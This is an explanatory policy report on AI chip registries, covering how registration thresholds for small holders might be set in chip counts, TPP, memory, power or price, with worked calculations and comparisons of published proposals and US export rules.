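# Exempting small users from AI chip registries: setting the threshold and checking the exemptions

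## What a chip registry is and why small users might be left out

An AI chip registry is an official record of who holds advanced AI chips, how many they hold, of what type and where. AI policy researchers developed the idea in 2023, partly to let governments see who could train the most powerful AI models and partly to help officials notice when export-controlled chips went missing. Most proposals would exempt people and organisations that hold only a few chips. This requires a registration threshold, the amount of hardware above which a holder must register, and a way to check that a seemingly small user isn't part of a larger one.

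### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip is a processor built for, or well suited to, training and running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers of large models connect thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Most AI clusters are each housed in a single large data centre, because communication between distant chips reduces efficiency.

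Two abbreviations that look almost alike measure different things. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP that went into training a model measures the size of the training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast hardware can compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the first as a rough proxy for what a model can do and the second as a measure of what a cluster is capable of training. The two are related as distance is to speed:

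total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Sastry and colleagues put the H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations per second, and assume that training achieves 30 per cent of it and that OpenAI's GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On those figures, a single H100 would need roughly 2,100 years to train GPT-4, eight would need about 270 years, and ten thousand would need 78 days. GPT-4 is an old model, and better algorithms mean its abilities can now be reproduced with less computation, but the gap between eight chips and ten thousand is the main reason people think small holders can safely be ignored.

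Chips also differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed holding into H100-equivalents. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. (On total processing performance, or TPP, the US export-control measure of chip speed, an H100 scores 15,824.)

### The life of a registry entry

A chip's registry entry would begin at the factory. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes an industry-standard identifier that factories burn into each piece of silicon during testing, before packaging. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip, but replacing it with a chosen number would mean opening the package and rebuilding the circuit. The blogger infers, without direct evidence, that TSMC, the Taiwanese company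 that fabricates most advanced AI chips, keeps an archive of these identifiers. The blogger urges TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive so that nobody could later delete chips from it unnoticed. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues were less confident about identification and called cost-effective chip marking an open question.

Under the scheme that Sastry and colleagues sketch, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every sale or other transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to find diverted chips and work out who was liable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US registry before the 2024 election, found that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could enforce registration at manufacture by dealing with two or three firms.

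Resales are harder to register, since each new owner must know about the reporting duty and comply with it. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for the United States making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves. Doing so would take a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology, and the group expected allies to object. Exempting small users saves almost no reporting work at the factory, where a handful of firms can report every chip. It saves work later, when the chips are spread among many owners.

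A chip's registry entry closes when the chip is scrapped. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes requiring owners to report chips that they resell, destroy or lose. It estimates, from a specification sheet and failure data on an older supercomputer, that about 5 per cent of data-centre AI chips fail each year, or about 50,000 in a stock of one million. An owner who reported working chips as dead could sell them on unrecorded.

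Balwit (2023), in the magazine *Asterisk*, considered a government agency the most plausible keeper of the registry, but thought an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it. Fist and Grunewald would give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

### How the early proposals treated small holders

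*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how governments might verify rules on large training runs, both within their borders and between countries. The scheme included a "chip-owner directory" that would track custody of each chip from the factory to its owner and be updated when chips were resold or damaged. It was not meant to cover small-scale training, and Shavit accepted that individuals might be exempt as long as they remained a small fraction of the whole.

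Balwit, who worked at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, presented the idea of regulating AI through chips to general readers. Balwit argued that this approach could reach the most dangerous models without burdening small academic projects or startups, but gave no threshold for separating the two groups.

Fist and Grunewald had a narrower aim, to stop smuggling. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, so they proposed a registry of those chips and random inspections to check it. They suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips "so long as that segment of the market remains small". They list this among ways to target the inspections better, but the paper leaves unclear whether small buyers would be exempt only from inspections or also from the registry. The difference matters because the registry would still be complete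 if they were exempt only from inspections.

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, asked how far a registry could exempt small-scale consumers and concentrate on large operators. They listed this among the questions governments would have to resolve before setting up a registry. Elsewhere in the same report, they recommended excluding small-scale computing from this kind of regulation in general, but they gave no figure for a registry.

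Shavit and the CNAS paper both make the exemption conditional on the exempt group staying small, but even a small share of all chips could be enough for several large training clusters. Fist and Grunewald estimated the stock of exported controlled chips in 2023 at one million and used 10,000 chips as the size of a large training cluster. If exempt users held 1 per cent of that stock, they would have enough chips for one large cluster. A smuggler would have to gather every exempt chip to build it, which is hardly realistic. But Fist and Grunewald also planned for a stock of ten million, of which 1 per cent would be enough for ten clusters, so a smuggler would need only a tenth of the exempt chips to build one. Regulators should therefore watch the absolute number of exempt chips as well as their share.

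### What exists in December 2026

No country appears to run a general chip registry. The closest US measure was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, no longer in force, which according to Sastry and colleagues required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large-scale cluster they acquired or possessed. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist were still recommending, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

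Several newer measures partly resemble a registry. BIS issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule tightens licensing for chip sales to overseas data centres and requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule governs transactions and does not cover chips inside the United States. New York opened a registration portal the same month, but *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that it registers large frontier AI developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, as developers, regardless of what hardware they own.

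The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, comes closer to tracking hardware. It would require a way to check where exported chips are, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which applies the requirement to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. A university in Ohio would have nothing to report, so even if the bill passes, it would not create a record of everyone who holds AI chips. The bill was one of three chip measures that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three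 export-control bills to the defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### The case for exempting small users, and the case against

A registry limited to data-centre AI chips would not cover phones, laptops or gaming machines, so most people would fall outside it even without a threshold. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022. The argument over small users concerns a much smaller group of university laboratories, startups, hospitals and the occasional hobbyist with a second-hand data-centre card.

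Privacy is one reason small users might be left out. With a registry, the state knows who owns powerful computers and where they keep them, and Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse that knowledge. This is a bigger concern for a person with two chips at home than for a cloud company whose data centres are visible from the air.

Another reason to exempt small users is that inspections would disrupt them more. Fist and Grunewald argue that inspections would barely disturb large data centres, which already replace failed chips routinely and would lose far fewer to inspectors than to breakdowns. But a laboratory with a single eight-chip server would lose an eighth of its computing power while one chip was away for inspection, and it may have neither a spare nor a technician.

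Officials' time is limited too. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts fewer than 600 BIS employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover hundreds of categories, of which semiconductors are only one. Exempting small users would save these officials more work on record-keeping than on inspections. In the CNAS design, the number of random inspections depends on the total stock of chips and the size of the cluster that inspectors hope to detect, so adding thousands of tiny holders would hardly change it. The extra work would be correspondence to correct out-of-date addresses, follow up on missed reports and reach owners who have never heard of the rule.

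The objection to exempting small users is that smugglers could use the exemption, since they already work in small lots. In one of the two main routes that Grunewald and Fist model, shell companies buy relatively low volumes of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. An exemption for small purchases would let these companies legally stay off the registry. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all smuggling to China in 2024 is 140,000 chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

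Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous holders but also registers more harmless ones. Missing a dangerous holder is much worse than registering a harmless one. A harmless laboratory that has to register loses some hours and some privacy each year, and there may be thousands of such laboratories. A missed cluster of 10,000 chips is rare, but its owner could train a powerful model unseen. This favours a low threshold, up to a point, because a low threshold makes a large cluster harder to hide. Hiding 10,000 chips takes ten front companies if holdings of up to 1,000 are exempt, but 1,250 if the limit is eight. Regulators are also less likely to learn that they have missed a cluster, since laboratories complain about paperwork and nobody complains about a hidden cluster. A regulator who listens only to complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

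Some dangers can't be addressed by any registry threshold. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with $200 and one GPU. Even a registry that covered every chip would have recorded only who owned that GPU, not what the owner did with it. Misuse on this scale is therefore a poor reason to register everybody, though it is a reason for other kinds of regulation.

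### Registration thresholds and training thresholds

Laws and proposals also use training thresholds, which regulate a training run once its total FLOP passes some figure, whatever hardware it uses. Executive Order 14110 contained both kinds of threshold, with one provision for companies with large clusters and another for developers planning very large runs. Balwit explains that a registry alone would not be enough because an organisation may own many chips and spread them over many small projects. Balwit would therefore have large holders "preregister" their training runs as well, probably with the body that keeps the registry.

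An organisation can be above one threshold and below the other. On the figures used earlier, 1,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in a little over two years. If the registration threshold were 2,000 chips, the owner would not have to register, yet the run could still cross a training threshold. A company that used 20,000 chips only to answer customers' queries would have to register, even though it might never train a large model. A user exempt from the registry may therefore still have to report a training run to the government. If a law treated the registry exemption as an exemption from reporting too, a small user could avoid reporting a large run by training slowly.

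## What to measure: chips, computing speed, memory or power

A regulator can set a registration threshold by number of chips, total computing speed, total memory, power use or purchase price. The choice affects who has to register, because two holdings that are equal on one measure can differ several-fold on another. It also affects how quickly the threshold becomes outdated as hardware improves.

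### Number of chips

The number of chips is the simplest measure, and Fist and Grunewald used it when they suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips. The number appears on the seller's invoice, and an inspector can check it by walking along the racks.

A chip count is an unreliable measure of computing power because chips differ so much in speed. AI developers often train models with 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits). At that precision, Nvidia rates the A100 of 2020 at 312 trillion operations per second, the H100 at 989 trillion and each processor in a GB200 rack at about 2,500 trillion. An exemption for eight chips would therefore cover about eight times as much computing power with GB200 processors as with A100s. It would also loosen with every new generation of chips, even if the rule stayed the same.

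It also isn't always clear what counts as one chip. Each GB200 processor contains two pieces of silicon in one package, so a rack has 72 chips or 144, depending on the definition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that US export rules measure performance at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by putting several weak chips on one board. A registry would need a similar definition if it counted chips, but not if it added up their speeds, because the total is the same however a chip is defined.

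### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added. For an H100, the calculation goes like this:

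1. The data sheet gives 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.
2. Half of that is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second.
3. 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

The halving and doubling cancel out, so one can multiply the data-sheet speed by the bit length. At 8 bits the H100 is twice as fast, and its score is almost the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Where formats give different scores, the highest counts. Advertised speeds can mislead because manufacturers often quote them with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data and doubles the H100's figure. BIS uses the figure without sparsity.

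Anyone with a data sheet can work out TPP, but the score depends on the manufacturer's honesty because the 2023 rule requires exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims. CSET found that chip factories lack the technology to screen their customers' designs for TPP and rely mainly on what those customers tell them.

BIS first applied TPP to single chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the measure to the combined computing power of a transaction, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Licence applicants must still state the total TPP of each AI item, chip by chip, according to an August 2026 copy of the US regulations on the website CustomsMobile. A registry threshold in TPP would therefore use a number that exporters already calculate.

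As chips get faster, a fixed TPP threshold exempts fewer of them, whereas a fixed chip count exempts more computing power. A limit equal to 16 H100s, or 253,184 TPP, allows 50 A100s but only six GB200 processors. If chips keep getting faster, a single desktop machine will eventually exceed that limit.

The formula for measuring computing speed can go out of date, as can the threshold. Before 2006, US export rules used a measure called composite theoretical performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it couldn't keep up with changes in computer design, and it rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised ones that mattered more for national security. A poor choice of bit length can also rank chips wrongly. The 2022 US definition of a supercomputer, as summarised by KPMG,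 is based on total speed at 64 bits within a set physical volume. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 processor performs about 40 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and an H100 performs 67 trillion. A registry that copied the 64-bit measure would rank the GB200 below the H100, although the GB200 is two and a half times as fast at the precision used for AI.

### Performance density

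BIS originally controlled chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. CSET describes how Nvidia legally designed chips for China that stayed under the data-exchange limit. BIS removed that limit in October 2023, but a speed threshold of 4,800 TPP on its own would have left another loophole.

If a designer cut the H100 into four small chips, each would score 3,956, below the threshold, but the four together would match the original. BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the rule by buying larger numbers of smaller data-centre chips. It could have lowered the threshold to 1,600, but CSET points out that this would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government didn't want to control.

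BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.4. Each small chip would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so the same density. An old, inefficient chip has a much lower density. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip faces the strictest controls if it has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The four small chips meet the second test. Splitting the H100 into ten chips of 1,582 TPP each would still avoid the strictest controls, though linking ten chips takes time and money.

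Density helps to decide which chip models a rule should cover, but it doesn't measure how many chips someone owns. It matters less in a registry that adds up each holder's TPP, because ten small chips then count as much as one large one. It could still help to exclude obsolete hardware, so that a university doesn't have to register a room full of old servers that would be very inefficient for training.

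### The memory gap

A limit based on speed alone also ignores memory. A chip training a model needs to keep the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in memory close by. An A100 with 80 GB has as much memory as an H100 but just under a third of the speed. Under a speed limit equal to 16 H100s, an exempt user could own 50 A100s with 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for the 16 H100s. The gap is wider with the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has a TPP of 2,368 and 96 GB of memory, so 106 of them would fit under the same limit, with about eight times the memory of the 16 H100s.

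Memory matters most for training runs spread over several sites. If the links between sites are slow, each site usually keeps its own copy of the whole model, so the memory at one site limits the model's size. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter, two for the correction to it and twelve for more precise records kept by the training software. Leaving aside working space, 1,280 GB is enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters, and 4,000 GB for one of about 250 billion.

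*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a memory limit in its draft treaty for this reason. The treaty would require governments to place all but the smallest sets of AI chips in monitored facilities. This would apply to any connected or co-located set with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. The paper still treats speed as the main unit because, it argues, memory and other features matter less for training.

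Each test catches some sets of chips that the other would miss. A memory test alone would miss one of the draft's examples of a covered set, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips. By Google's specifications, these have only 1,024 GB of memory between them but are as fast as about 30 H100s.

The memory limit may become outdated sooner than the speed limit, since manufacturers have been adding memory even to chips that are no faster. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, lists Nvidia's H200 with almost the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, at 141 GB, and AMD's MI325X with 256 GB. Ten H200s or six MI325Xs would exceed the 1,280 GB memory limit while staying well below the speed limit. Some of their owners will have bought the extra memory to run existing models, so a regulator that adopts the draft's memory limit should expect to register more of these users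 each year unless it raises the limit.

BIS has also begun to pair speed with memory, but it measures memory bandwidth rather than capacity. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), chips for China can get case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, as the legal news site JD Supra explains. It affects how quickly a chip can run a large model, whereas capacity determines whether the model fits in memory.

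### Electrical power and purchase value

The advantage of power is that someone other than the owner can measure it, because an electricity company can read the meter without entering the building. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, partly because of their power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

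Exempt users draw little power. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kW, or roughly 20 kW including the rest of their two servers, and a public fast charger for electric cars can draw more. An electricity meter also doesn't show what the power is used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power readings could reliably reveal what even known AI chips are doing if a government were trying to hide it. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than look for secret data centres.

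A power threshold also loosens as chips become more efficient. A limit of 11.2 kW for the chips alone would exempt 28 A100s, which together are as fast as about nine H100s. The same limit would exempt nine GB200 processors, which together are as fast as 23 H100s. Power is better suited to large sites, such as those above the European Union's 500 kW reporting threshold for data centres.

Purchase value is convenient because customs officers and accountants already record it. But the same money buys much more computing power in some chips than in others. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The RTX 4090, a high-end Nvidia gaming card, cost $1,599 at its launch in 2022. At that price, $500,000 would buy 312 cards, with the combined TPP of about 104 H100s. Prices also fall as hardware ages, so a server that was over the limit when new could be exempt when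 resold.

### Three holdings compared

The table compares 16 H100 chips, 48 RTX 4090 cards and one GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 processors work together. Each threshold is set at the level of 16 H100s and covers only holdings above it, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The figures for speed, memory and power are based on Nvidia's specifications, and those for power include only the chips or cards. The price of the cards is their launch price, and the price of the rack is a rough outside estimate.

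| Unit | 16 H100s | 48 RTX 4090s | One GB200 rack | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 | 48 | 72 | Cards and rack |
| TPP | 253,184 | 253,670 | 2,880,000 | Cards and rack |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 1,152 GB | about 13,400 GB | Rack |
| Power | 11.2 kW | 21.6 kW | 86.4 kW | Cards and rack |
| Purchase value | about $500,000 | about $77,000 | about $3 million | Rack |

The rack is over the threshold in every unit, and it is as fast as 182 H100s. The 16 H100s are exactly at the threshold and stay exempt, but one more would put them over it in any unit. Whether the gaming cards are exempt depends on the unit. They count as almost twice as large as the H100s by power, but less than a sixth as large by value.

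On TPP, the 48 cards are over the limit by just 0.2 per cent, and selling one would make the owner exempt. Even so, TPP probably overstates their speed in training. The RTX 4090 reaches its top 16-bit speed only when it also keeps its running totals in 16 bits. Developers usually prefer 32-bit totals in training because they are more accurate, but the card then runs at half the speed. For that kind of work, the 48 cards are closer to eight H100s than to 16. But the card's successor, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory instead of 24, and 48 of those would be over both the speed and the memory limits.

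### Whether gaming cards should count

US export rules treat gaming cards leniently. BIS leaves out chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 exceeds that threshold, at about 5,285, but CSET cites it as a card that can go to China under an expedited procedure, which requires the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. To decide whether a chip is meant for data centres, officials look at its features, such as a socket for fast connections, and at the manufacturer's advertising. But a buyer can still fill a server rack with cards marketed for gaming.

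Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and would count any hardware that could train or run AI models once the total is large enough. This seems the better approach for a registry, because leaving out gaming cards altogether would let someone build the equivalent of a large holding from parts sold in ordinary shops. TPP overstates how capable such a cluster would be, since the RTX 4090 has little memory and lacks the direct chip-to-chip link of Nvidia's data-centre products. But a regulator would still want to know about a cluster of 2,000 cards.

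Counting gaming cards would hardly affect people who play games at home, because one RTX 4090 is about a forty-eighth of the speed limit in the example. Businesses with many gaming machines are the awkward cases. The draft's wording includes chips that are merely in the same place, so an internet café with 48 top-end computers would count as a covered set, and an animation studio might too. A regulator could ask such businesses for a short declaration, or count gaming cards only when they are in servers. The second option would miss a café owner who trained a model, though slowly, on the machines after closing time.

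Governments can count gaming cards toward an owner's total without recording every sale. The draft treaty asks them only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An RTX 4090 is just over a third of an H100-equivalent, so a sale would have to include at least three to exceed that threshold.

Small owners shouldn't have to learn the TPP formula to find out whether they are exempt. The registry could publish the TPP and memory of each chip model, so that owners would only have to multiply these figures by the number of chips they have and add up the results. A laboratory with ten 80 GB A100s and twelve RTX 4090s would have about 113,000 TPP, or 45 per cent of the speed limit in the draft treaty, and 1,088 GB, or 85 per cent of the memory limit. It could buy two more A100s and stay exempt, but a third would put it over the memory limit and it would have to register.

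## How high to set the threshold

After choosing a unit, a regulator needs to choose a number. Published figures range from 16 to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The most systematic method is to start from a training compute threshold and calculate how much hardware could complete a run of that size in a given time. The result depends heavily on how long a run the regulator is willing to leave possible on unmonitored hardware.

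### From a training threshold to a number of chips

Rearranging the earlier formula for total FLOP gives the length of a training run, with "utilisation" as the share of peak speed achieved in practice:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues apply this calculation to 16 H100s. Their draft treaty would make an international body approve and monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP, and it would ban runs above 10²⁴. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. The calculation goes like this:

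1. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.
2. Sixteen of them at 50 per cent utilisation perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
3. At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
4. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

The owner of 16 unregistered H100s could finish a training run that needs approval in about a week, but a banned run would take two years. The limit on unregistered chips therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the approval rule.

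These times depend heavily on the assumed number format and utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and the 30 per cent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, the same 16 chips would need 24 days and almost seven years. A regulator who trusted those slower figures could exempt 53 H100s and expect a banned run to take two years, but a skilled developer using 8-bit numbers would finish it in about seven months. It is safer to assume the best performance that developers can achieve.

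Regulators can also fix the time and solve for the number of chips. To make a forbidden run take at least two years, they would set the limit at 160 H100s for a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,600 for a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the limit favoured by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

The arithmetic does not determine the two-year figure. A longer run gives officials more time to notice it and is more likely to be overtaken by better chips or methods. But clusters do not suddenly become capable at a particular size. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a smaller cluster can usually do the same work as a slightly larger one given slightly more time.

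The draft treaty also has a third training limit, which bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. This limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving powerful models that anyone can already download. The 16-chip threshold fits it badly, because 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days on the same assumptions. The threshold would have to be below two H100s for this to take two years.

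### The reasons for 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as a compromise between security and practicality. They think the training that 16 H100s can do in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, since models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. They also wanted unmonitored sets of chips to be small enough that combining many of them for one large training run would be difficult.

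Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and nobody would cross the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. Hobbyists training small models would be unlikely to pass 10²² FLOP by accident, because that would take 16 H100s running continuously for a week. The paper predicts that even a 16-chip limit would be challenging to enforce, because small sites are hard to find. One reason it gives for choosing 16 is that lower limits would be even less feasible.

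This reasoning only partly applies to a national registry that uses the same threshold. The judgement that small-scale training is safe depends on the treaty's other provisions being in force, including a ban on research into more efficient training methods. Without that ban, people will be able to do more and more with 16 H100s.

The paper accepts that the limit might have to be lowered, for example to eight. That would double the times, to about 15 days for 10²² FLOP and four years for 10²⁴. The lower limit would still exempt a standard server with eight H100s, the sort of machine a university group might buy, but not the same server with newer chips.

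### Other published thresholds

Executive Order 14110 set its hardware threshold far higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) quotes the definition, which covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The rule BIS proposed under the order (Federal Register, 2024) kept the 10²⁰ figure but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and left out the single data centre condition.

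Neither text specified the bit length of an operation. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, but at 8 bits it takes about 50,500. A threshold in TPP would avoid this ambiguity.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted BIS to build a chip registry using the order's threshold. But it noted that a cluster at that threshold could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 11 days at full speed, and that 10¹⁹ FLOP per second might be a better threshold. To the nearest power of ten, that is the speed needed to finish such a training run in three months.

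*How to Catch a GPU* includes two proposals, one by Aguirre and one by Miotti, that each set two hardware thresholds. Clusters above the lower threshold would need a licence or monitoring, and clusters above the upper one would be illegal. BIS's 2025 AI diffusion rule, an export control, allowed many foreign buyers about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence.

The table converts these figures into H100s. Where there is a range, the lower number assumes 8-bit operations and the higher one 16-bit operations.

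| Source | Original figure | H100-equivalents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | Find out who could train the largest models |
| Aguirre, upper threshold | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | Ban larger clusters |
| Miotti, upper threshold | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 5,000–10,000 | Ban larger clusters |
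| Future of Life Institute, alternative | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 5,000–10,000 | Report clusters that could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three months |
| AI diffusion rule | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | Let smaller foreign orders go ahead without a licence |
| Aguirre, lower threshold | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 500–1,000 | License or monitor clusters |
| Miotti, lower threshold | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 50–100 | License or monitor clusters |
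| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | Make banned training too slow on unmonitored chips |

The time formula accounts for the whole gap between the top and bottom rows, a factor of about 3,200 (50,000 H100s versus 16). The BIS proposal covered training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the order's threshold would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 23 days, while 16 H100s would need two years for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, about 32 times as long. Multiplying 100 by 32 gives the factor of 3,200.

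BIS could accept a short time because its separate training threshold would still have applied to a large run on a smaller cluster. BIS mainly wanted to know what American industry could offer national defence, and it expected companies to answer honestly. The draft treaty is meant for governments that suspect each other of cheating, so the unmonitored chips must be too few to matter even if their owners lie.

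A licence exemption for exports has a different aim, which is to limit how much one buyer can receive in a year. A limit of 1,700 H100-equivalents is sensible for commercial orders, but it would be poorly suited to a registry intended to reveal large training runs, since 1,700 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week.

### How many holders each threshold would catch

A registry with a very high threshold would cover most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a handful of companies. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds for models and clusters.

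Much less is known about small holders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of computing power in a category called "Other", which would include most of them. It also attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so it can't show how many organisations use them.

Data on individual clusters have a similar gap. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from public sources and estimated that these made up 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. They included only systems with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so the cut-off was around 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI has since stopped maintaining the dataset, according to its *GPU Clusters*.

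Scher and colleagues fitted these data with a Pareto distribution, a curve that describes quantities such as wealth, where a few large holders have most of the total and small holders far outnumber them. They concluded that a registry starting with the largest clusters would quickly cover most of the chips but would reach most of the clusters later. That is very plausible for large sites. But for recent clusters of 16 to 2,000 H100s, the curve is mostly extrapolation, and there seems to be no public count of how many sites a threshold of 16, 100 or 1,000 would cover.

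Lowering the threshold could greatly increase the number of sites a registry has to cover. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 160,000 H100-equivalents, which could be in 16 sites of 10,000, 160 sites of 1,000, 1,600 sites of 100 or 10,000 sites of 16. The registry would have to cover 625 times as many sites in the last case as in the first to account for the same computing power.

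As the threshold falls, the number of registered owners would at first grow more slowly than the number of sites, because many of the sites added between 100,000 and 10,000 belong to companies that are already registered and have inventories of their chips. At 100 or below, more of the new owners would be organisations without compliance staff, such as universities, hospitals and startups. Even so, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) predicts that a memory limit equivalent to 16 H100s would exempt many ordinary users, including film studios that render images on graphics cards with a cheaper kind of memory.

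### Whether registration is cheap enough for a low threshold

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that the threshold for registering data-centre chips could be fairly low. The report concerns AI chips with built-in security processors that could prove how owners use the chips. Governments would need a register of older chips, which would lack these processors. Aarne and Petrie argue that the register would cost little to manage, and that if small holdings proved more dangerous than expected, officials would already know where to find them. They also expect the first census to be easy, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips and already keep records for export controls.

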